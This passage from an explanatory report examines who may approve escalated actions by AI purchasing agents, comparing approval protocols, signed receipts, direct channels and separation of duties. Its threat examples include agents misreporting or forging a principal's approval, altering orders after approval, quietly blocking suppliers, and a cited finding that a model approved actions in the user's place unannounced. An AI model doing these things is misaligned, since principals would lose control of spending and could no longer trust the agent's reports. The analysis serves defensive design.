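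If the supervising agent refuses every new supplier except one, it has in effect chosen the supplier, although it has approved nothing and Dana reserved that choice for herself. A firm that lets intermediaries refuse should therefore require them to give reasons and keep the refusals where Dana can review them. BIAN keeps each notice permanently, even after someone dismisses it, which would let an auditor count how often an agent stops work without good cause.

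### The Human Escalation Mechanism

Sato's Human Escalation Mechanism covers the whole life cycle, from hold to log entry. It is an internet draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF and that lapses after six months unless its author renews it. The current version is dated 5 September 2026. Sato intends it for the standards track, but the IETF has not adopted it. The status record for the June version described it as an individual submission and listed no responsible area director. The text is still unsettled. One version omitted the definitions of its main decision types, which the next version restored, and one passage still refers to five types although the draft defines six.

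Only natural persons whom the operator has registered may decide. The draft calls them "human principals", which is broader than the meaning of "principal" in agency law, since a colleague of Dana's could be one without having given the agent any authority. The mechanism therefore requires a human to decide, and is principal-only if Dana is the only person registered. Registering only Dana could break another of the draft's rules, which requires a second person wherever the software checks reviewers for fatigue. As an exception to human resolution, the draft allows automatic approval in some lower-value cases when nobody answers.

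| Decision | Effect |
|---|---|
| Approve | The component runs the policy check and carries out the action if the policy permits it |
| Approve with constraints | The same, with extra conditions in the policy check |
| Redirect | The agent may take a different, specified action if the policy permits it |
| Terminate | The session ends and the component revokes the agent's mandate |
| Defer | The person gets more time, once per request |
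| Approve with payment | The agent gets a larger resource budget |

For the $4,000 order, Dana could redirect the agent to a supplier the firm already uses, or approve on condition that the order goes out within an hour. "Approve with payment" applies when the agent runs short of a resource, such as the tokens a language model consumes, and does not refer to paying suppliers.

None of the six types is an ordinary refusal. A seventh type, "deny", exists for two kinds of request, in which the component asks a person to clarify or confirm an action beforehand. The draft leaves open whether "deny" should remain a separate type. If the firm requires confirmation for orders from new suppliers, Dana can deny this one. If the policy sends her an order in the general way, she would have to redirect the agent, terminate its session or let the request expire. Termination revokes the agent's mandate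 and requires a written reason, while an approval usually requires none. A reviewer who has to shut down the agent and write an explanation to stop one doubtful order may well approve it instead.

An approval under the draft does not override a policy that forbids the action. After Dana approves, the component checks the order against the firm's policy. Sato's reason is that the person judges whether the action is appropriate in context, the policy determines whether it is permitted, and the two questions belong to different authorities. A policy that forbids Dana's agents to spend more than $50,000 therefore blocks the $60,000 order even if she approves it.

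To let Dana release the $7,200 order, the firm's policy must send it to her and permit it once she has approved. If the policy only forbids the purchasing agent to spend more than $1,000, her approval has no effect until somebody changes the policy.

### The buyer's approval and the seller's

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles: the shopping agent, the trusted surface, the payment credentials provider, the merchant and the merchant's payment processor. The user consents on the trusted surface. Because the protocol treats an agent as a potential attacker, this surface must run on deterministic code, and no language model may handle its messages or do any of its processing.

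If the user is present, the trusted surface shows the final purchase for approval. A sample confirmation request in AP2's documents lists one Holland Lop rabbit at $150, the merchant's name and the total. If the user will be absent, the user signs an "open" mandate in advance, with constraints such as a list of permitted merchants. The shopping agent later signs a "closed" mandate for one purchase and presents both mandates.

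The merchant must check the closed mandate against every constraint before completing the sale. If it does not recognise a constraint, it must treat that constraint as failed. When it cannot evaluate a constraint, the purchase may go back to the user for direct approval. When the mandate does not permit the purchase, the attempt ends with an error. If Dana's open mandate listed only known suppliers, the new supplier could not approve the $4,000 order on her behalf and would have to turn it away until she signed a mandate that covered it.

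This comes close to principal-only resolution but leaves two gaps. In one of AP2's two arrangements, the agent's provider runs the trusted surface and signs the mandate with its own key, so the merchant must trust that the provider asked the user. The provider must also keep the key out of the agent's reach. Version 0.2 also leaves delegation between agents out of scope, so it has no rules for Dana's supervising and purchasing agents. The protocol is still developing, and AP2's home page links to news of planned standards work on agents at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

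In Sill, the seller decides whether a held order goes through. If the known supplier in Dana's $7,200 order uses the service and has a rule that holds orders above $5,000, the supplier's owner or administrator reviews the order. The owner is pleased with the sale and approves it, and the service charges the firm's card. Nobody at Dana's firm has approved the order, even though it exceeds the purchasing agent's $1,000 limit.

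The owner's approval confirms that the supplier is willing to sell. It protects the supplier against fraud, pricing mistakes and orders it cannot fill. It cannot expand the buyer's mandate, because the supplier has no authority over the money of Dana's firm. The supplier also profits from the sale, so it is a poor judge of whether the firm should buy.

Sill follows this division in at least one place. For shops on Shopify, an approval fails if the total, including tax and shipping, exceeds the maximum in the mandate that the agent signed, so the merchant cannot approve an order above the buyer's cap. But the cap protects Dana only if the agent copied her limit correctly. Under AP2, the user or a trusted agent provider signs the original constraints.

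The two kinds of approval can work together, and Sill describes its mandates as compatible with AP2's model. Dana would approve the purchase, the supplier's software would verify her mandate, and the supplier's owner would then accept or decline the order. Dana's firm should log the owner's answer as an acceptance, because an entry that says only "approved" could later be mistaken for Dana's consent.

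Allowly and BIAN do not tie approval to either side. With Allowly, the customer's application sends the request to a configured approver. The vendor intends this for cases where the user's authorisation is valid but the action needs "a separate authority", so Dana's consent alone would not be enough. BIAN accepts approval from one, two or several approvers, and describes it as an attestation by a human or a system. High-risk tasks also need an attestation from a governance role, which the protocol separates from the executive role. A firm could configure either product to require Dana's approval, but neither requires it by default.

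### Orders that an intermediary could approve

Under attenuation, the supervising agent could approve the $1,800 order if Dana had allowed it to pass its authority on. A firm might still send that order to Dana, because the identity test is much harder to get wrong than a comparison of mandates. Letting only Dana approve escalated orders also protects her reserved decisions from errors in the firm's records. The $4,000 order exceeds the purchasing agent's $1,000 limit, so it reaches her even if the firm has forgotten to record her exception for new suppliers. The log is easier to read too, because every approval in it is Dana's.

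The hold has to apply to the purchase, not just to the purchasing agent, because otherwise the supervising agent could place the $1,800 order itself.

The main drawback is delay. If the agents escalate 30 orders a week, the supervising agent could have approved 24 of them, and Dana takes three hours to answer on average, the rule adds 72 hours of waiting across those 24 orders. It also takes 48 minutes of her time, at two minutes per order. Much of the waiting may be harmless, because equipment is often not urgent. But the deadline in Sill's sample request is one hour after the hold, so an order might lapse during a long meeting. Under Sato's broader hold, one pending question can also delay other actions that need no approval.

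A rough calculation shows when asking Dana is worthwhile. Let q be the probability that she would stop a bad order that the supervising agent would have approved, L the loss from that order, w the cost of waiting and t the cost of her time. Asking her pays if

qL > w + t.

If q is 1% and the firm would lose the whole $1,800, asking Dana saves $18 on average. Two minutes of her time cost $2 at $60 an hour, so the rule saves money as long as waiting costs less than $16. Waiting is likely to cost less than that for a spare printer, but not for a part that a stopped machine needs today. The benefit shrinks if a known supplier would refund a mistaken order, or if Dana receives so many requests that she stops reading them.

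Dana can shorten the queue and keep the rule by raising the purchasing agent's limit to $2,000. The $1,800 order would then need no approval, but nobody would review it. Letting the supervising agent approve such orders would keep some review, but Dana would have to rely on its judgement and on the firm's record of its limits. For orders from new suppliers, Dana decides how to weigh review against delay, and she already accepted the delay when she reserved those orders for herself.

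## Keeping the question and the answer intact

Naming Dana as the only resolver leaves open how the question reaches her and how her answer gets back. For the $7,200 order, the purchasing agent may report to the supervising agent, which writes to Dana in the firm's chat application and passes her reply to the control component. Any of these intermediaries can change the outcome without claiming a right to approve. The supervising agent might write "routine parts order, OK?" and leave out the price. It might report that Dana agreed when she had only asked a question. The purchasing agent might change the delivery address after she has agreed. In each case the log would show an approval by the principal.

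### Relayed approvals

A relayed approval reaches the agent through an intermediary, as when the supervising agent tells the purchasing agent "Dana has approved the $7,200 order". The report may well be true, but the purchasing agent has only the supervising agent's word for it, and the supervising agent could not have approved the order itself because its limit is $5,000. If its word were enough, it could exceed that limit by attributing the approval to Dana. Agency law similarly does not let suppliers rely on an intermediary's own claim to be authorised.

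An honest intermediary can still give a false report. Dana might reply "fine, but check the warranty first", and a model that shortens this to "approved" has dropped her condition. When several orders are waiting at once, as on the morning in the example, a reply of "yes, go ahead" could refer to any of the four.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and several of its rules bear on relayed approvals. It defines a "principal" as anyone whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. That covers Anthropic, the operator who builds a product on the model, and the user. A party's role in the conversation determines whether it is an operator or a user, and software can fill either role. When one copy of Claude directs others, it acts as their operator or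 user, and whatever they send back is a "conversational input", the same category as a search result or a shared document.

The direction of the message therefore matters. If the purchasing agent reports upwards that Dana has approved, the supervising agent should weigh the report as information, because Anthropic wants Claude to treat even instructions in such inputs as "information rather than as commands". If the supervising agent sends the same sentence downwards, the purchasing agent has more reason to act on it, because it comes from a party whose instructions carry weight.

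Anthropic also limits trust in text within a user's message that purports to come from the operator. Unless something verifies the text, Claude is right to be wary of giving it more trust than it gives the user. By the same reasoning, the supervising agent's statement that Dana approved should get only as much trust as the supervising agent itself, which is too little for a $7,200 order. Anthropic also prevents operators from granting users more trust than operators have themselves, much as attenuation prevents an agent from delegating more authority than it holds.

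Claude can follow unverified text that asks for more caution, since it would have followed the same request from the user. A purchasing agent that reasoned this way could act on "Dana says no" without proof but would need proof of "Dana says yes". These rules are general, and Anthropic expects to publish more detailed guidance for settings where several models work together.

The core of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, is the Chain of Command, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. A ranking of instructions can determine whether an instruction such as "Buy from this supplier" prevails over a conflicting one. A relayed approval such as "Dana has approved this" needs a further check, because it is a claim about something that happened and the sender's rank cannot make it true.

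### Instructions to a model and checks by the system

A model may not follow its developer's guidance. Anthropic warns in the preface to the online edition of its constitution that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals. A purchasing agent trained to doubt relayed approvals may reject most false ones, but the firm cannot know in advance which false approvals the agent will accept.

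A check enforced by the system does not depend on what the model concludes. *Delegation as Data* (2026), an article on confining subagents with policies written in the Cedar language, calls for limits that hold whatever the prompt contains and whether or not the subagent cooperates. A policy component outside the model makes the decision. At Dana's firm, the purchasing agent could therefore conclude that Dana has approved an order and still be unable to place it.

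*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) includes a proof that delegation cannot remove a requirement for human approval. Suppose a request passes through n agents or services. Let hᵢ be 1 if the rules for the i-th of them require human approval, and 0 if they do not. The requirement for the whole path is

h = h₁ ∨ h₂ ∨ … ∨ hₙ,

where ∨ means "or". If a single step needs approval, h is 1, and the algorithm answers "approval required" unless it finds evidence of approval. Passing the task to one more agent adds a term to the formula but cannot turn a 1 back into a 0.

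The proof does not specify what counts as evidence. If the firm's component accepts a line of text reading "approved by Dana", the supervising agent can write that line itself, and the algorithm will release the order as designed.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) contrasts good and poor evidence using two invented log entries about an agent that emails a firm's documents. In one entry, the agent names a specific grant of permission, which an auditor can look up in the server's own record. In the other, it notes only that someone confirmed the email in its chat interface. The confirmation may have been genuine, but the agent's note is the only evidence of it. One proposed fix is to have the email gateway check the grant before delivering the message, which would stop an unapproved email instead of exposing it afterwards.

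A product may not put the question to the user at all. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. It found that under Claude's "Needs approval" setting, a model sometimes reviewed an action in the user's place without notifying the user. In the paper's example, Claude created an email draft by itself, and the underlying request was marked as requiring no approval. An unsent draft can do little damage, but a user who had chosen that setting would expect to see the request and would have no reason to look for decisions made without them.

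A system can also enforce an approval without establishing that the approver had authority to give it. Blycha and colleagues describe how an approval in the messaging service Slack changes what an agent running under the OpenShell software can reach. The change takes effect before anyone has settled whether the person who clicked had that authority. Dana's firm therefore needs both the resolver check and better evidence of her answer than a message that says she gave one.

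### An authorization receipt for the $7,200 order

A digital signature can carry Dana's answer safely through intermediaries she has no reason to trust. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), the internet draft cited earlier for its criticism of OAuth, develops this idea. In its scheme, a person signs one exact action before it happens, with a key that the company running the approval software does not hold.

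The process starts with a structured description of the action. For Dana's order it might look like this, with the draft's field names and invented values:

```
{
  "ep_version": "1.0",
  "action_type": "purchase.order",
  "target": { "system": "orders.firm.example",
              "resource": "order/7731" },
  "parameters": { "supplier": "known-supplier-12",
                  "item": "label-printer",
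                  "quantity": "6",
                  "amount": "7200.00",
                  "currency": "USD",
                  "deliver_to": "warehouse-2" },
  "initiator": "purchasing-agent",
  "policy_id": "orders-over-5000@v3",
  "requested_at": "2026-10-07T10:00:00Z"
}
```

Two programs could write this record with the fields in a different order or with different spacing. Schrock therefore requires a canonical form, a standard way of writing the record that removes such differences. The software then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of fixed length:

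h = SHA-256(canonical form of the order).

Changing the quantity from six to seven, or changing the warehouse, produces a different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second record with the same fingerprint. If the purchasing agent alters the order after Dana has approved it, the fingerprints no longer match and her approval does not apply.

The hash protects only what the record contains. If the firm leaves out the delivery address, the agent can change the address without changing the hash. But if the record is very complete, even a small change can require a new signature. If a shipping charge raises the total from $7,200 to $7,236, the order is a new action and Dana has to sign again. The firm has to decide which details matter enough to ask her again when they change.

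The software places the hash of the order in what Schrock calls an authorization context, which also records the conditions of Dana's approval. Dana then signs this context.

| Part of the context | Value for this order | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action hash | The fingerprint h | Using the approval for a different order |
| Policy hash | A fingerprint of version 3 of the ordering policy | Relying on an approval given under other rules |
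| Audience | The firm's ordering system | Presenting the approval to another system |
| Approver | Dana's identifier | Counting another person's signature as hers |
| Random values | New for each attempt | Reusing an approval or combining parts of two attempts |
| Validity period | 10:00 to 10:15 | Acting on an old approval |

The random value that identifies the attempt must come from the system that relies on the approval, or from another component that system trusts. If the software that presents the approval chose the value, it could pick one that matched an approval it already had.

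Dana's phone then displays the order. It must build the display from the record that produced the hash, not from a separate description, so that the supervising agent cannot show her "routine parts order" instead of the price. Dana confirms with a fingerprint or a PIN, and the phone signs a hash of the whole context. Because the context contains h, her signature covers the order as well as the conditions. If she refuses, the phone signs the refusal in the same way.

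Schrock distinguishes three arrangements for storing Dana's signing key. The recommended one stores it in her phone or in a separate security key and requires a fingerprint or PIN for every signature. A software key on her computer gives less assurance. In the third arrangement, which Schrock includes only to describe older systems, the company running the approval service logs Dana in and signs for her. The receipt has to be labeled to show this, and readers should treat the receipt as the company's statement that Dana approved.

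Once Dana has signed, the supervising agent can carry the approval to the ordering system. It might delay or lose the approval, but it cannot forge her signature or change the order without invalidating it, so the purchasing agent no longer has to decide how far to believe the supervising agent.

Before it places the order, the ordering system recomputes the hashes, verifies the signature and checks that the approval is still within its validity period. It also determines independently who had to approve, since otherwise an agent could present a valid signature from the wrong person, and it rejects any approval signed by whoever proposed the action. Finally, it evaluates the firm's current policy again because, in Schrock's view, a person's approval does not exempt an action from later rule changes. If the firm has replaced the ordering policy since Dana signed, the policy hash no longer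 matches, and the system refuses the order.

The check returns "satisfied" if the evidence meets the requirements, "refuse" if something definitely does not match, and "indeterminate" if the system could not obtain information it needed, such as whether the firm had revoked Dana's key. An indeterminate result never counts as a pass. Even "satisfied" does not authorise the purchase, because Schrock treats the receipt as evidence for an authorization server, which makes the decision. The firm still has to confirm there that $7,200 is within Dana's $50,000 limit.

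Both the signature and the purchase must fall within the validity period. If Dana signs at 10:12 and the ordering system does not process the order until 10:20, she has to sign again. The fifteen-minute period comes from Schrock's sample. A firm whose approver usually takes three hours to answer would need a longer one, which would give prices and circumstances more time to change.

An approval also works only once. The ordering system marks it as used in a single indivisible step, so if two copies arrive together, only one can succeed. If a connection fails and the purchasing agent cannot tell whether its order went through, it can retry with the same approval without buying six more printers, as long as the retry goes to the same system.

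After the purchase, the software assembles a receipt from the order, the context, the signature and the record of use. It adds proof that the receipt is in a log designed to reveal later changes. An auditor can check all of this without contacting the company that ran the approval. The central piece of evidence comes from Dana's device, unlike the entries in an ordinary audit log.

These protections depend on where the firm puts the check. In Schrock's strongest class, the system that carries out the action must verify the approval, so only someone who controls that system can bypass the check. In the middle class, a separate layer stands between the agent and the credentials. This layer protects well against an agent's mistakes, but someone who controls its code can bypass it. In the weakest class, the action goes ahead regardless and the receipts serve only for audit. A firm could have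 valid receipts for every order Dana approved and still have no way to block an order she hadn't approved.

### What a receipt does not prove

A valid receipt proves that a key registered under Dana's identifier signed this order, but not that Dana held the key. If she gives a colleague her phone and PIN, the colleague's signature looks exactly like hers. The firm's directory of approvers links the identifier to Dana, so the receipt is only as reliable as the firm's procedure for enrolling people.

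Control of the directory matters for the same reason. A company that runs both the approval service and the directory cannot forge a signature made with Dana's key, but it could register its own key under her name. Schrock therefore requires the customer's organisation to sign the directory or, if the provider runs it, to have a second party confirm each new entry. If only the provider signs the directory, the receipt deserves no more weight than the provider's word.

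A receipt also cannot establish what Dana saw. An approver could sign one action believing it is another, which Schrock calls the gravest risk in the protocol. The software on Dana's phone must build the display from the signed record, but the signature alone does not show that it did. An optional extension lets the signature cover a fingerprint of the display text, but even that does not prove that the text appeared on the screen. For valuable actions, Schrock requires a second display that the approval company does not control. For example, Dana might receive the supplier's amount and account details separately through the ordering system and compare them with what her phone shows.

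A signature records that someone was present and performed an act of approval, but it doesn't show that Dana understood the order. She may have misread the quantity or acted under pressure. Schrock would reserve signed receipts for rare, high-risk actions, such as the draft's example of a $2.4 million bank transfer, because people who sign all day stop reading. A firm might reasonably use a signed receipt for Dana's $7,200 order if such orders are unusual, and an ordinary login if they arrive every hour.

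The receipt also does not establish that the purchase was lawful or safe, or that the supplier shipped the printers. If the firm revokes Dana's key an hour after the purchase, the receipt still verifies, because it shows validity only at the time of purchase. The guarantee of single use covers only systems that share one record of used approvals, so if the firm ran two ordering systems with separate records, each might accept the same approval once.

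The evidence that the design works is still thin. Schrock writes for EMILIA Protocol, Inc., the company whose protocol the draft describes, and the draft expires on 10 February 2027. Formal models check that approvals move through their states correctly, but do not yet cover the directory. The draft requires the reference software to lower the rating of a directory that only the provider has signed, but the software does not yet do this. The check that runs before a purchase has one reference implementation, and its 27 test cases come from the same code repository. A separately written program passed 164 tests in July 2026, but they came from an earlier, smaller set.

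### A direct channel to the approver

Signing protects an answer that passes through intermediaries. A firm can also send the question by a route that avoids them. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard from the OpenID Foundation, an industry body for login protocols. It lets a program request approval from someone who is not using that program and may be on a different device.

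In Dana's case, the control component would send the firm's login server a request that names Dana as the person to ask. The server contacts her phone over its own connection, and she logs in there and agrees or refuses. The component either checks the server for the result at intervals or waits for a notification. If she agrees, the server issues it an access token. The supervising agent carries neither the question nor the answer, so it cannot shorten the question or misreport the answer.

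The program that starts a CIBA request still supplies some of what Dana sees. It can include a short "binding message", which appears both on her phone and where the request began, so she can tell that the two belong together. If the purchasing agent starts the request, it writes that message. The firm should therefore let only the control component start requests, using the order it is already holding.

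A direct channel also does not tie Dana's answer to a specific order. Her approval may produce a token that allows its holder to "place orders", so a token issued for $7,200 of printers could be used to buy $7,200 of something else. OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests can describe the requested permission in more detail, and the ordering system can compare the order with that description, but the token still carries no signature from Dana. If only the firm's own ordering system has to check her approval, a direct channel and a detailed token may be enough. A signed approval is more useful when a supplier or an auditor has to check it without trusting the firm's servers.

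The login server is also an intermediary. It chooses which phone to contact and reports the response, so anyone who can replace the phone number or device registered for Dana can answer as Dana. With CIBA, the firm has to trust only one party, the login server, which it can secure and audit more easily than a chain of agents.

### The duties of those who deliver requests

Sato's Human Escalation Mechanism also forbids intermediaries from altering or summarising a request on its way to the human. Whoever writes a summary chooses which facts Dana considers, so the ban is reasonable even though a busy approver will want a short version. An accurate summary such as "six printers from a known supplier" can lead her to approve a price she would have questioned had she seen it.

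Dana can have a short version without letting an intermediary write it. Her phone can show a fixed set of fields from the full record, such as supplier, price, quantity and delivery address, and let her open the rest. The firm needs to inspect that set only once, because it is the same for every order. A model that writes summaries chooses what to include each time, so nobody can review all its choices in advance. For high-value actions, Schrock requires the firm to register the display template with its policy, so that the approver's signature covers the template too.

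An intermediary that knows something useful can add a comment under its own name, next to the unaltered request. For example, the supervising agent might have noticed that the same printers cost less last month. Schrock allows the agent that proposed an action to attach one of six standard reasons for asking, such as that the action is irreversible or exceeds the agent's authority, with a note of at most 280 characters. Dana's signature proves that the reason was part of what she signed, but not that it was true. Her phone has to mark the note as untrusted, because someone who has manipulated the agent can also influence what it writes.

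A chat application should not guess which order Dana means by "yes, go ahead", or treat "fine, but check the warranty first" as an approval. It can send her back to the request, where she chooses "approve" or "refuse" for one numbered order. If she wants to attach a condition, the component should hold a revised order for her to approve, because a condition in a chat message only binds people who read it.

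Carriers can also fail by delivering nothing. If the ordering system accepts only Dana's signed approval, an intermediary that suppresses her messages cannot cause a purchase, but it can block one, and a reader of the log may then conclude that Dana ignored the request. The delivery service should therefore record when the request reached her device and report a failed delivery to the component at once. Otherwise the deadline may pass without Dana seeing the request, even if she was available to answer it.

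## When the principal should not decide alone

Principal-only resolution protects Dana from her agents and from anyone who carries messages between her and them, but it doesn't protect the firm from Dana. Suppose she sets up a company that exists only on paper and tells the supervising agent to buy $4,000 of equipment from it. The purchasing agent stops because the order exceeds its $1,000 limit, the control component holds the order, and Dana signs her approval on her phone. Her signature is genuine, nobody has altered the order, and $4,000 is within her $50,000 limit, so the order passes every check and the firm's money goes to Dana.

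The traditional safeguard is separation of duties, the rule that the party who requests an action may not also approve it. This rule conflicts with principal-only resolution whenever the principal is also behind the request, as Dana is here.

### The origins of the rule

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists "separation of privilege" among its design principles for secure computers. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust opens the lock. The paper's examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

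The two-key principle doesn't specify which part of a job each person should do. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, draw an answer from business practice, dividing a purchase into four steps: authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorising payment. If a different person performs each step, the firm's records should match what is in the warehouse unless some of those people conspire. Someone who performs all four can order from a fictitious company and pay it for goods that never arrive, which is Dana's scheme. Clark and Wilson also suggest choosing at random who performs a step, so that conspirators cannot count on being assigned to the same purchase.

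Later work distinguished static from dynamic forms of the rule, which Simon and Zurko (1997) survey in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*. Under static separation, nobody may ever hold both the requester and approver roles. An auditor can check this by comparing the lists of people in each role, but a small firm may not have enough people to fill the roles separately. Dynamic separation lets one person hold both roles but restricts how that person uses them. For example, Dana might submit her own order and approve a colleague's on the same day, but she may not approve her own. A looser version checks who has already handled each order and lets one person take several of the steps, but never all of them.

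A firm can easily set up static separation among software agents, since it can create as many as it likes and give each a single role, but this adds no independent parties if Dana directs them all. The approving agent would approve the fictitious supplier as readily as she would, even if a separate agent made the request.

### One party or two

For a single action x, let R(x) be the set of requesters and P(x) the set of approvers. Separation of duties requires that

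R(x) ∩ P(x) = ∅,

which means that the two sets share no member. Principal-only resolution requires that P(x) contain only Dana. Whether she can satisfy both rules depends on whom the firm counts as a requester.

If the firm counts only the account that submitted the order, R(x) contains only the purchasing agent, so Dana may approve. If the firm counts Dana and her agents as one party, R(x) also contains Dana, and her approval is self-approval. Nobody could then approve the order, because Dana is the only permitted approver and the rule against self-approval excludes her.

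Each way of counting fits some orders. If the purchasing agent found a supplier Dana has never heard of, she sees the order fresh and may catch a mistake. But if she dictated every item, her approval only repeats her instruction. Software can't easily distinguish these cases, since most orders combine something the principal asked for with something the agent chose.

Ibrahim and Li want agents to have their own identities instead of impersonating their users, and to act only under a user's delegation. Separate identities help an auditor see who did what. They also make self-approval harder to notice, because the request and the approval appear in the log under different names. A system that enforces separation of duties therefore has to record both which agent submitted the request and whose delegation it acts under.

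The firm needs this protection because Dana spends its money and not her own. If she used the same agents to buy a printer for her home, she would be the only person who could lose by her approval, and a second approver would mostly slow her down. At work, the possible failures are more varied:

| What goes wrong | Only Dana approves | Only a colleague approves | Both must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
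| An agent chooses a bad supplier | Dana may catch it | The colleague may catch it | Either may catch it |
| Dana sends an order to her own company | No check | The colleague may catch it | The colleague may catch it |
| The colleague wants an order that Dana does not | Dana can refuse | No check | Dana can refuse |
| Dana and the colleague conspire | No check | No check | No check |

Replacing Dana with a colleague would solve the firm's problem, but her agents could then spend under her mandate without her consent.

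### How current systems count people and agents

Schrock's draft on authorization receipts bars the "initiator" of an action from approving it, and describes the initiator as "typically an AI agent or automated process". Dana can approve an order she told the purchasing agent to place, because her identifier differs from the agent's. A firm that wants to exclude her has to leave her off the list of approvers for that kind of order. Schrock acknowledges that the rule does not protect against collusion, a coerced approver or one person who controls several registered identities.

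Code-hosting platforms are stricter. Programmers there propose a change as a "pull request", and a project can require other people to approve it before it takes effect. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, can write and submit pull requests. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that a user's own approval of a Copilot pull request does not count toward the required number. GitHub explains elsewhere that the person who asked for the change can still approve it, but someone else must also approve it before it can go in. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* says the rule is meant to ensure an independent review. The rule has no effect in a project that requires no approvals.

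GitLab, a competing platform, reaches a similar result by naming the human who started the agent as the author of the request to merge its change. GitLab's *Composite identity* describes a login token that combines the agent's account with that human's, and the agent may do only what both are allowed to do. The log still attributes the agent's work to the agent's account. GitLab reasons that, for compliance, prompting an AI system to write code is equivalent to writing it. It cites compliance frameworks, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on corporate financial reporting, that typically bar people from approving their own changes for production.

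GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a page for the platform's own developers, explains the risk of making an agent's account the author of a request. By default, GitLab prevents authors from approving their own requests, but if the agent's account were the author, the person directing the agent could approve its work. A project can also bar anyone who committed code to a change from approving it. GitLab therefore records the human as the committer of changes that the agent pushes directly, even though it names the agent as the author of the code.

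The attribution depends on a human starting the agent. When an automatic trigger starts it, GitLab records the agent's account as both author and committer. Under those rules alone, the person who set up the automation could approve everything it produces. Dana could likewise write a standing instruction to reorder toner every month and then approve each order, unless the firm treats whoever wrote the instruction as a requester of each order.

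Since 1 September 2026, administrators have also been able to count Copilot's approval toward the number of approvals required, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). By default, GitHub treats Copilot's reviews as comments. Administrators can restrict the feature to certain files, and a Copilot approval lapses if someone adds new code. The announcement does not specify whether Copilot may approve changes that it wrote. If so, a developer in a project that requires one approval could get both the code and its approval from Copilot, without a second person reading the code.

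Cloud providers apply separation of duties to requests for temporary administrator rights. Google Cloud's *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access Manager* states the rule as "You can't approve your own request", and Microsoft's *Approve activation requests for group members and owners* has an equivalent rule. Microsoft also bars software accounts from approving requests. Google Cloud's *Configure Privileged Access Manager settings* bars them by default but includes a setting to allow them. Oracle's *Advanced Access Requests Can't Be Approved by the Requester* extends the ban on self-approval to requests submitted on another person's behalf.

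As stated, these cloud rules bar the account that submits a request from approving it. If Dana's agent uses its own account to request access, the rules exclude the agent but leave Dana free to approve. If the agent logs in as Dana, they exclude her, because the system treats her and the agent as one requester. A firm that gives its agents separate accounts, as it should, may therefore also allow their principals to approve what are in effect their own requests.

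### Consent and independent agreement

A firm can keep both protections by requiring whoever holds the authority to consent to every escalated action, and an independent person to agree as well for listed actions. The constraint on requesters and approvers then applies only to the independent person. Dana's answer counts as her consent, whether or not the request originated with her.

In the resolver check, an order on the list would stay pending until both answers had arrived:

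```
consent = principal approved the order
          and order in authority(principal)

independent = someone in reviewers(order) approved it
              and is not in requesters(order)

if consent and (order not in listed or independent):
    request.state = APPROVED
```

Here `requesters(order)` must include the purchasing agent, the supervising agent and the person they act for. The firm sets `reviewers(order)`, and neither Dana nor her agents may change it.

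Dana's consent gives the purchasing agent authority for the order, while the colleague's approval only removes an obstacle. Because the colleague passes on no authority, attenuation does not require the colleague to hold a spending limit of $4,000. Someone in accounts with no power to buy anything could review the order, provided the firm has given that person the right to block it. It helps if the reviewer does not report to Dana, since a subordinate may hesitate to refuse her.

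For many purchases, one approver can have both authority and independence from the request. This is true of the person above Dana who approves the $60,000 order, if that person didn't ask for it. Ordinary management has long worked this way, with an employee asking and a superior approving. Agents create a difficulty because they send Dana requests for orders within her own limit, so the person who wanted the purchase is often also the person with authority to approve it.

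The list should include the $4,000 order, since Dana could own the supplier. It probably doesn't need the $1,800 order to a known supplier, because that supplier exists and the loss would be small. The firm should also list changes to the controls, such as approving a new known supplier, changing a supplier's bank account or appointing a reviewer. If Dana could make her paper company a known supplier by herself, the next order to it would be treated as routine.

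*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that would cover the supplier list. The paper deals with the documents that agents rely on rather than with the agents' actions. In its opening example, a procurement agent retrieves an old version of a policy and approves a vendor under a risk threshold that the company had replaced long before. In ContextNest, agents may use only published versions, and nobody may publish a version they wrote, even if they are otherwise entitled to review documents. The server enforces this, so a modified client program can't skip it.

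The rule applies only in what Sulpovar and colleagues call governed mode. In the default mode, the system approves a new document as soon as someone creates it, which suits a person working alone but would let Dana extend the supplier list without anyone else seeing the change. Governed mode also depends on recording the right author. If Dana's agent edits the list and the system records the agent as the author, Dana might publish the change herself, so the firm would need to attribute the agent's edit to her, much as GitLab does with code.

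### Requiring several approvers

A firm may want more than one independent person to approve the most dangerous actions. An m-of-n rule requires approval from any m of n named people. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) turns this rule into a test that software can run. The firm's policy lists the eligible people and their roles, and sets how many must sign and how long after the first signature the others may sign (fifteen minutes by default).

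The test passes only if enough people on the list have signed the same order, none of them is the initiator, and no person or signing key appears twice. An incomplete set of approvals authorises nothing. Checking the keys catches someone who has registered one phone under two names, but the firm has to prevent one person from registering two phones under different names when it enrols approvers. Schrock also warns against confusing this test with splitting a secret key into shares. Combining enough shares proves that someone collected them, but not that several people reviewed the order.

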